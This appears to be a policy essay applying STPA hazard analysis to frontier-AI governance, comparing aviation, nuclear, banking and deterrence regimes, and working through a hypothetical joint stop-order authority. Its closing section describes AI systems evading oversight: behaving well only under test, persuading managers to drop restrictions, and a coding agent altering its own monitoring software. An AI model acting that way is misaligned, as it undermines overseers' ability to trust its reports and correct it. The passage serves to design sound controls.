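The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for 193 countries but cannot compel them to comply. A country that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO, which cannot fine it or ground its airlines.

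Countries enforce ICAO standards by deciding whose aircraft may land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. It downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. The EU bans some airlines altogether. ICAO therefore sets the shared goal and provides some of the feedback, but leaves sanctions to its members.

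Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of the improvement came from better aircraft and national regulators, so the figures don't isolate the effect of countries checking one another.

The Boeing 737 MAX tested this arrangement. Most countries relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the aircraft, so a dangerous flaw in its flight-control system spread around the world. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, other countries could correct the FAA's mistake without waiting for it to act, and China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

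Denying access works in aviation because an international airline has to land in other countries, but an AI developer can create a danger without selling a model abroad, or at all. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points out that a government could build a powerful model for military use without caring whether it met the rules for American distribution.

Aviation also has more slack than AI development. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Airspace is divided into distinct sectors, and wide gaps between aircraft give controllers time to correct a mistake. In an AI race, one company's progress can quickly change what its rivals feel they have to do.

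### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives do. An insurer that the companies own together requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

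Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. The blogger aashishreddy argues that shared accident insurance under the Price-Anderson Act also encourages operators to monitor one another.

No American power reactor has suffered a meltdown since, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. But INPO worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems fixed. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A harsh INPO report then helped push out the company's top executives.

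*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes nuclear safety to decades of trial and error, shared information and training, national regulators, and some self-regulation. INPO is therefore good evidence that peers can strengthen a regulator, but much weaker evidence that they can replace one.

Another important difference from AI is that most American utilities in 1979 were regulated monopolies in their own territories, so an operator lost little by helping another. The developers in the earlier payoff table are hostages of each other too, but they race anyway to win the lead. If there were no lead to win, going fast would only make them worse off.

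### Banks before 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, several agencies served as controllers for individual American banks, but none was responsible for the risk that the whole system would fail. Precautions that protected one bank could therefore make the others less safe.

Suppose ten banks each hold assets worth 100, bought with 5 of their own capital and 95 of borrowed money. Their regulators require capital worth at least 5% of assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, each bank has 4 of capital left, enough to hold assets of only 80 under the rule. To comply, it sells assets worth 19 and repays some of its debt.

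One bank could probably do this without affecting the market. If all ten sell at once, prices might fall another 2%. Each bank then loses 1.6 on its remaining assets, which leaves it with capital of 2.4. That supports assets of only 48, so the bank has to sell about 30 more. Each regulator sees its own bank doing what it should, even though the banks' combined sales make the crisis worse.

Five large investment banks had joined a voluntary supervision programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two of them, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September and said that voluntary regulation didn't work. Melissa Spencer's MIT thesis *Engineering Financial Safety* (2012) applied STAMP to the financial crisis, using Bear Stearns as its case study.

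In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings regulators together to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Congress could do this because it already had authority over all the agencies involved. Governments also contained the 2008 crisis partly by lending money to failing banks, and there may be no comparable rescue after an AI catastrophe.

### Nuclear-armed rivals

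No authority can give orders to all the nuclear powers, yet none of them has set off a nuclear weapon by accident in a populated area or launched one because of a false alarm. Leveson's 2019 essay covers the engineering behind part of that record, including how to prevent an inadvertent detonation or launch and how to intervene once somebody has released a weapon.

She credits conservative design, especially simple mechanical devices and the avoidance of software in critical functions. For future command systems, she recommends removing unnecessary complexity, using less technology, keeping AI out and developing better analysis methods. She gives the example of a fictional missile-defence system that sends its "fire enable" and "fire disable" commands through different channels. If the enable command is delayed, it can arrive after the disable command and leave the launcher enabled, even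 though the suspected threat has turned out to be friendly.

The essay proposes no arrangement between rival states, and Leveson says that as an engineer she can comment only on the engineering. Its advice is still relevant because a state can follow it alone. A state can usually make accidental launches less likely without giving up much military strength, whereas a developer that takes extra precautions may lose the lead. Leveson's advice also does nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, which the nuclear powers have tried to prevent mainly by threatening retaliation.

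### An industry body for AI

The AI industry has also considered peer control. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power and concluded that similar schemes could play an important role in AI. They mention the Frontier Model Forum, an existing consortium of AI companies.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the SEC. According to Kahn, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants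 a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year. A consultancy that works with securities litigators thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

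Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare evaluators paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated before 2008. They want money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe", and they want developers' funding commitments tied to guaranteed access, including to models that companies use only internally. Without that access, the evaluating body would miss the kind of internal testing that led to the summer's intrusions.

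Safety evaluators can be funded by companies that benefit from accurate ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of an American institute that rates cars for safety with money from car insurers. Insurers pay when a car causes harm, so they want accurate ratings. A similar arrangement for AI would need insurers with a lot of money at stake, and so far insurers have been reluctant to cover the worst risks.

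The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The voluntary White House accord followed in September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. The accord looks more like the SEC's voluntary programme than like INPO, which had the backing of a regulator and an insurer.

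### When does restraint become a cartel?

In the payoff table, both developers gain if they agree to be careful. But US law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so the agreement that would end the race may be illegal. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects such agreements.

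A court may have to decide whether competing AI developers can legally agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged pact to do so. Their main evidence is the public support that the other companies' leaders gave to Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

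Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns and alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. That statement said rivals were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about cyber threats, if the sharing was properly designed. The same reasoning could cover incident reports and newly found weaknesses in models. It doesn't clearly cover agreements about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development. So developers can share warnings fairly safely, but they take a legal risk if they agree with one another to stop development.

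Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, and that AI companies sought a broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators supported an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

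Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures, and the court rejected that argument. Even with official guidance, private plaintiffs could still sue.

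There are good reasons for the suspicion. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could similarly turn a shared minimum standard into a maximum. An exemption would be safer if a government approved each agreement and could withdraw its approval, but the government would then be a controller above the companies.

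### Deterrence by sabotage

States can restrain each other without permission from a competition authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that they can do it through threats. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says it already roughly describes the situation among the great powers. It proposes making MAIM more stable by clarifying what would trigger an attack, building data centres away from cities and making projects easier to inspect.

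Leveson describes an earlier act of sabotage, the Stuxnet worm, in control terms. The worm corrupted the process model of the controller for Iran's uranium centrifuges, so that it registered them as spinning too slowly. The controller then sped them up and wore them out.

The payoff table suggests that sabotage deters a state from going fast only if it leaves that state worse off than being careful would. Against a careful rival, a state expects 60 from going fast and 50 from being careful. If successful sabotage removed both the state's advantage and the added danger, returning it to 50, the state would lose nothing by trying to go fast, even if sabotage usually succeeded. If sabotage instead left the state expecting only 20, going fast would be worse than being careful once the chance of successful sabotage was above 25%.

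Critics doubt that the threat would work as described. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence and whether threats to attack AI projects would be credible or stabilising. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is, so they could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. OpenAI took weeks to notice what its own agent had done in Australia, and a foreign intelligence service could easily be slower.

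MAIM also has a different goal from a safety controller. Under MAIM, states act against attempts at dominance, so they might sabotage a careful project near the front and leave a reckless one further back alone. MAIM could still reduce danger by making states less willing to race, but its enforcement methods include attacks that could start a war.

### The case against a controller at the top

Some people would rather have no single controller even if one were available. They usually propose polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities make and enforce rules, as in aviation. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, found that fishers, farmers and herders had often managed shared resources for generations without someone above them imposing rules. Successful groups tended to monitor their members and punish violations lightly at first,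 then more severely. They also needed outside governments to respect their right to organise, which is roughly what AI companies lack when they want to agree on a pace of development.

One objection to a single controller is that the industry might capture it. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams for a demanding certification process, while start-ups don't. Rules that the largest developers help write could keep start-ups out without making those developers much safer.

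A controller could also abuse its position. If it could stop every training run, whoever controlled it could exempt a favoured company or a secret government project. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even an evaluation body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would have early access to every developer's models. A single theft could compromise the security of all the developers.

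The other worry is that one mistake would affect everyone, as with the approval of the 737 MAX. But having more controllers doesn't always help. Suppose each of three countries has its own regulator, and each regulator independently has a 10% chance of setting a rule too loose to prevent a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single regulator. If every dangerous training run needed all three regulators' approval, the chance that they would all make the mistake would be 0.1%. (In exchange, any one of them could block a safe run.)

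Separate regulators are therefore most useful when the harm stays local, or when each can stop what the others have wrongly allowed. Aviation regulators in other countries could protect their own passengers from a mistake by the American regulator, but national AI regulators can't all protect their own citizens from a catastrophe that begins in another country.

The usual way to avoid concentrating power is to limit what the controller can do and have others check it, as in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the federal government could halt a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department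 would have to bring the case, and only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could order the halt.

This would make it harder for an official to shut down a company for political reasons, but it could also make the controller too slow, since it would have to wait for an imminent risk and then for a judge. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival bill in the House. A narrow mandate limits the harm a captured controller can do, but it doesn't prevent capture. Truthout notes, for instance, that developers might pay the evaluators.

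### Where peer control has worked

The table compares conditions that seem to have helped in aviation and nuclear power. Four fields are too few to show that any condition is necessary.

| Condition | Civil aviation | US nuclear power | Banks before 2008 | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, 193 countries | A few dozen companies | Five in the SEC programme | Perhaps 5–10 companies |
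| Little to gain from neglecting safety | Mostly | Mostly, after 1979 | No | No, if the lead is worth enough |
| Members can see one another's practices | Audits | Inspections by peers | Poorly | A little, through evaluators and shared incident reports |
| A painful sanction | Loss of landing rights | Premiums and a regulator's shutdown order | Weak, and firms could leave | Weak at home, almost none between rival states |
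| A well-understood technology | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |

The only condition that frontier developers clearly meet is that there are few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international governance could focus on 5 to 10 companies. A small group is easier to monitor, but the banking programme failed with only five members, while aviation has succeeded with 193.

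The sanction seems more important, and governments could supply it. If the United States gave an industry body the power to keep an unsafe model off the market, or required insurance that depended on the body's inspections, American developers would be in a position more like that of nuclear operators. Their peers would oversee them with expertise that the government lacks, backed by the government authority that INPO had lacked at Peach Bottom. Rival states would need something closer to the aviation model, in which each can deny the others something valuable. Chips and market access are the obvious candidates, though neither gives Washington and Beijing equal power over each other.

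The lack of understanding would be harder to fix. Dulac and colleagues note that the organisations usually praised for high reliability have almost complete technical knowledge of their work and use fairly stable processes. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with dozens of similar plants and years of operating experience. An AI developer inspecting a rival might find the same precautions it uses, without either company knowing whether those precautions would work on the next model.

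## What does hazard analysis recommend if no top controller can be supplied?

If nobody can supply a controller above competing developers, a hazard analyst can still keep an empty box for it in the diagram and specify what that controller would have to do, or leave the box out and demand more of each developer.

### A stop order, worked through

Suppose the United States and China set up a joint authority whose only control action is to order every developer above a stated capability level to slow or stop. The short STPA that follows is an illustration, not a published analysis.

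The loss to prevent is the death of a large number of people. A good statement of the hazard is "A developer trains a model above the stated capability before anyone has shown that the developer can contain it." This is better than "Developers train unsafe AI." Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it doesn't identify the condition that engineers have to prevent. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that developers must not train above that capability until someone has shown that they can contain the model.

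The analyst then asks how the order could lead to the hazard. The last two rows of the table are both errors of duration.

| Unsafe form | How it could happen | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The authority never issues the order | A developer's test results stop arriving, and officials assume that nothing has changed | Officials treat a missing report as a sign that the developer has crossed the line |
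| The authority orders only some developers to stop | The official list omits a new company, which hires the idle engineers and rents the idle chips | The order covers anyone above the stated capability, whether or not they are on the list |
| The authority issues the order too late | Testing, reporting and deciding together take longer than the model needs to become dangerous | The whole sequence, including the shutdown, fits within a fixed number of days |
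| The authority lifts the order too soon | One test score falls just below the line, and officials let training resume | Developers restart only after several tests show a clear margin |
| The authority keeps the order too long | Nobody is responsible for reviewing it, and developers who think it pointless start training in secret | The authority reviews the order on fixed dates and publishes its reasons for keeping it |

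If an order to stop covers only some developers, work shifts toward the companies it missed, much as braking on only one side makes an aircraft turn.

Keeping an order in place too long is a less obvious unsafe control action. In STPA, every unsafe control action has to lead to a listed hazard, and an order kept too long mostly delays benefits such as new medicines, which aren't on the list of losses. It qualifies here because of the secret training. An analyst who also wanted to count delayed medicines would have to add them as a loss at the beginning.

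The timing requirement needs a number. Suppose a model could become dangerous 60 days after crossing the line. If developers test every 30 days, take 10 days to report, wait 15 days for a decision and need 7 days to shut down, the order might take effect only after 62 days. Testing every two weeks would reduce this to 46. However, STPA can't supply the 60-day figure. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD seconds" in their braking requirements as a placeholder for a figure engineers can calculate from runway length and aircraft speed. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how long a model takes to become dangerous.

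Leveson gives some general design rules that would also apply to the authority. A command that reduces a hazard should have several possible triggers, while a command that increases one should need several inputs. Either government should therefore be able to order a stop alone, but both should have to agree to lift it. The MIRI draft treaty follows only half of this rule, since a monitored run needs both countries' approval to start but either country can veto a pause.

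Permissions to resume should also expire. Leveson describes an engineer who issued a command to close the weapons bay door of a B-1A aircraft while a mechanic had it blocked for maintenance. The command stayed active for several hours, and when the mechanic's block came off, the door closed and killed a worker. Similarly, a developer shouldn't be able to use permission from March to train a much more capable model in September.

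The developer might also fail to carry out a correct order from the authority. An email acknowledging the order would be like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, which showed only that a signal had been sent. A meter on the data centre's power supply would be more useful, although the developer could still be training somewhere else.

### Filling in the empty box

Governments could use these requirements if they ever decided to create such an authority. Until then, the control structure has no top-level controller, and STPA offers limited help with that gap. Leveson and Thomas restrict hazards to states that the system's designers can control, so an analyst working for one AI developer would treat a rival's reckless training run as an outside condition, like the weather, rather than as a hazard.

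The analyst can widen the system boundary to include the rivals and name someone responsible for all of them. Someone can take on this job even if nobody designed the group of competing companies. Leveson argues that many social systems, such as public health and the financial system, evolved without a designer, and that any effort to improve them amounts to redesigning them.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson assigns each controller responsibility, authority and accountability. An analyst can write "responsible for keeping all developers within the limit" in the diagram, but only governments can give the new body the authority to do so. They would also have to decide to whom it answers.

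Leaving the job unassigned is a problem even if every company is conscientious. In Leveson's scheme, designers are responsible for the hazards they can control themselves and for any requirements that designers of the larger system pass down to them. If nobody designs the larger system, nobody tells each developer its share of the joint constraint.

### Treating rivals like the weather

The alternative is to leave rivals outside the system boundary and have each developer plan for the worst case, in which competitors steal its models, copy its published methods and ignore precautions.

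Each developer faces stricter requirements without a top controller. Under the public's limit of 5 percentage points from the earlier examples, a controller above two developers could allow each to add 2.5 points of risk. Without one, developer A has to allow for the most that B might add. If that is 4 points, A can add only 1. If it is 5, A can add nothing, and if it is 6, A can't guarantee that the total stays within the limit even by closing down.

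Leveson expects something like this when engineers consider only part of a system. People planning a spacecraft launch might be able to control a hazard through the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures or a combination of these. If they look only at the spacecraft, they may have to compromise its design much more. An AI developer that can't rely on anyone to screen orders for synthetic DNA might likewise have to make its model refuse more questions about biology, including some from legitimate scientists.

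The companies' published policies contradict what worst-case analysis recommends. OpenAI, for example, may relax some requirements when a rival is less careful, whereas the analysis recommends tightening them. OpenAI's reason is understandable, because stricter precautions put a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage when its rivals are taking few.

Worst-case analysis leads to the strictest requirements when a developer has the most to gain by ignoring them. In the earlier payoff table, a developer facing a fast rival expects 0 if it is careful and 10 if it is fast. Suppose the stricter requirements reduce a careful developer's chance of winning from 20% to 10%. It now expects −10, so the gain from dropping its precautions rises from 10 to 20.

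Competition can then weaken the requirements. Leveson describes her student Matthieu Couturier's analysis of American drug regulation after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn. The reforms focused on the Food and Drug Administration and didn't account for the role of others, particularly doctors, in drug safety. Couturier concluded that the pressures that had weakened the old safety controls remained and would probably undermine the new ones.

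Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that preventing accidents usually makes an organisation more productive, because accidents are so disruptive and because operators can concentrate on efficiency when they don't have to worry about causing a tragedy. This is a good argument for many precautions. Better security, for instance, protects a developer's own secrets as well as the public. The argument is less convincing when a precaution delays a developer by months in a race and most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

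### An order of preference

Whichever boundary the analyst chooses, Leveson would have designers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, or if doing so would mean giving up too much else, they should make it less likely, then reduce the harm if it happens, and prepare plans to limit the damage.

Leveson illustrates the choice with a robot that inspects and waterproofs the heat-resistant tiles on the Space Shuttle. The robot might tip over when it extends its arm. A very heavy base would eliminate this hazard, but it could injure someone, and workers might not be able to push it out of the way in an emergency. A wider base wouldn't fit through the door. She therefore considers adding legs to steady the robot. The legs create new hazards, because the robot might extend its arm before the legs are out or drive away before they are in.

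The table applies the same order to a hazard from the summer of 2026, an AI agent accessing computers without permission.

| Step | Example of a measure | Who could do it without a top controller |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Nobody builds agents capable of breaking into other people's computers | No one; a developer can give up only its own agents |
| Make it less likely | Developers test such agents on computers with no internet connection | Each developer, for its own tests |
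| Reduce the harm if it happens | Software cuts off an agent at its first contact with an unapproved computer | Each developer, for its own agents |
| Prepare to limit the damage | Hospitals keep offline backups and practise working without their networks | Each government or hospital |

Eliminating the hazard everywhere requires every developer to take part, which is hard to arrange without a top controller. The measures lower in the table need much less cooperation. A country can protect its hospitals without anyone else's agreement, and the protection works against criminals as well as AI agents.

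Without a top controller, most of the practical recommendations come from the less preferred end of Leveson's order. That may be tolerable for computer intrusions, where a hospital can restore its records from offline backups. It would be a poor substitute for prevention in a catastrophe with no recovery, such as an engineered virus that kills people.

### Does the method ever say not to build?

An STPA won't usually recommend abandoning a technology, partly because of how the method defines a hazard. Leveson and Thomas count a state as a hazard only if designers never want the system to enter it. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though every midair collision requires it, because if designers never wanted aircraft to fly, "we would not be building aircraft".

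A company that exists to build superintelligence can't treat the existence of a superintelligent system as a hazard in its own analysis. For Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, that is close to being the main hazard. The company and the drafters could both carry out STPA correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether to proceed. Leveson accepts that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree to avoid.

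The US Department of Defense, for example, requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards: an accident that sets off a nuclear explosion, a deliberate launch without proper orders, an inadvertent launch, and inadequate security. A launch that the president has properly ordered isn't on the list. Engineers can make the weapons very safe by this standard without reducing the danger of a nuclear war that somebody chooses to start.

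Leveson allows for a decision to stop. If designers can't handle some hazards adequately, or can do so only through unacceptable compromises, they should document the problem. Someone then has to decide "about the risks of using the system". Under a safety policy she models on NASA's, the designers present the remaining hazards to the customer for acceptance.

Frontier AI doesn't have a customer in this sense. A dangerous model could harm people who have never used it, and nobody can accept the risk on behalf of all of them. Deciding whether to go ahead is therefore another job for the missing controller, and without one, each developer decides for itself. If six developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47%.

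The handbook comes closest to a flat prohibition when it discusses development processes that skip the early work on concepts and requirements. It says engineers who work that way "should not be building safety-critical systems". A critic could apply this to companies that train a model first and discover many of its abilities afterwards. The companies could reply that they publish safety frameworks before training, so they haven't skipped this work completely.

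The sociologist Charles Perrow was more willing to give up a technology. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads quickly between them. He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what society would lose without it. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, including DNA research, and keep improving others, such as aviation and chemical plants.

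Perrow asks whether society should have the technology at all, whereas STPA normally assumes that it should. But the answer depends on judgements that people can reasonably dispute. Giving up nuclear power, for instance, may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. For frontier AI, the consequences of keeping the technology and of giving it up are both very uncertain, and someone would still need the authority to make every developer accept the answer.

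### Company management or slow standards?

Leveson prefers to make company management responsible for safety, which fits her warning about slow standards. She says that without committed leaders, everyone else's efforts in an organisation are "almost doomed to failure". Relying on management suits AI developers fairly well in one respect, because their managers learn about a new model months before a standards committee could.

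The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows what can go wrong. The plant's designers had relied on tests showing that the catalyst pellets didn't react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that workers used to warm the reactors. The composition of the pellets later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. During a restart, the two substances reacted, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and a reactor exploded. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants.

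Shell had a safety management system but wasn't following it. Partly because of limited resources, the Dutch regulator expected operators of dangerous plants to find their own shortcomings. Its annual inspections mainly checked that the right documents existed. Shell's management was in the best position to know about the catalyst, but nobody outside the company made sure it used what it knew.

Slower institutions could sensibly set rules that rarely need revision and leave the technical details to companies. Leveson suggests monitoring the assumptions behind a safety analysis, which would have prompted new tests when the catalyst changed. A similar rule for AI might invalidate earlier safety results once a developer changes how it trains a model. That rule could stay in place for years, even if companies changed their tests with every model.

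### No probabilities and no political will

STPA does not produce probabilities, which matters in the payoff examples, where a small change in the added risk can decide whether a developer races. It also matters to a government that has to divide its money between AI and other dangers.

Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before a detailed design exists, and perhaps not afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. Records of past accidents don't help much when the new system is very different from earlier ones. They add that people are bad at estimating the chance of unusual events, and that engineers on real projects have wrongly dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely.

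In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. By that definition, a missing controller is a serious risk whatever probability anyone assigns to the catastrophe. The definition is useful for finding weaknesses but less useful for choosing between them, since a harmless activity can also have weak controls. Leveson partly addresses this by ranking hazards by severity, and sometimes by how easily engineers could reduce them. A government deciding how much growth to give up for safety would still want at least a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

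Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems that other methods miss. In a 2022 comparison that Leveson describes, two expert teams separately analysed part of a fertiliser plant without knowing that it had had a hydrogen fire. The team using HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation, recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the shutdown logic that had contributed to the fire. The STPA team found the flaw with fewer than half as many people. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and a result from one plant is weak evidence of how STPA would perform on rival states.

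A society-wide analysis would also be much harder. Leveson describes an eight-person team that analysed a partly automated aircraft assembly process in three weeks. The team's facilitator could meet the experts on each part of the process one at a time. For frontier AI, many of the relevant experts work for competing companies or rival governments and have reasons not to share what they know.

STPA also can't make Washington and Beijing want a joint authority, though its defenders could reply that it can help design one in advance. A 1984 study that Leveson cites claimed that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage, and that changing them later can be extremely expensive. If governments wanted a stop order after a disaster, they would benefit from having already settled who could issue it and who could lift it. But the design would help only if leaders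 then chose to use it.

### When the process can influence its controller

According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller usually supervises the level below and has "better capability or information" for judging it. An air traffic controller, for example, can see more of the airspace than any one pilot. People may lack this advantage when they supervise an AI system that understands its own work better than they do.

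Such a system could influence its overseers through the reports they rely on. It might behave well only when it recognises a test, or persuade a manager that a restriction is unnecessary. A coding agent might alter the software that monitors it. The diagram would still show commands going down and feedback coming up, but the AI would be using the feedback to influence which commands it received.

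Defenders of STPA can reasonably reply that the method already allows for hostile interference. In the fourth step, analysts can ask how an adversary might falsify, delay or block commands or feedback, and they could treat the AI as that adversary. Leveson and Thomas also say that a mistake about who controls whom usually makes little difference to the results, because the later steps tend to reveal the same problems.

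The reply works for finding scenarios. An analyst who considers false feedback would probably derive a requirement for measurements that the AI can't alter, such as a separate power meter or a test hidden from the AI. The requirement is harder to meet if the AI also helps design the tests, writes the monitoring software or advises the officials who interpret the results. Several apparently independent checks could then fail together.

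A top controller would have the same weakness if it relied on the same AI systems. A joint authority with legal power over every developer might still approve a dangerous training run because models had helped write the safety case and the official review. Its designers would need to put at least some testing and decision-making out of the models' reach before the models became capable enough to influence that choice.
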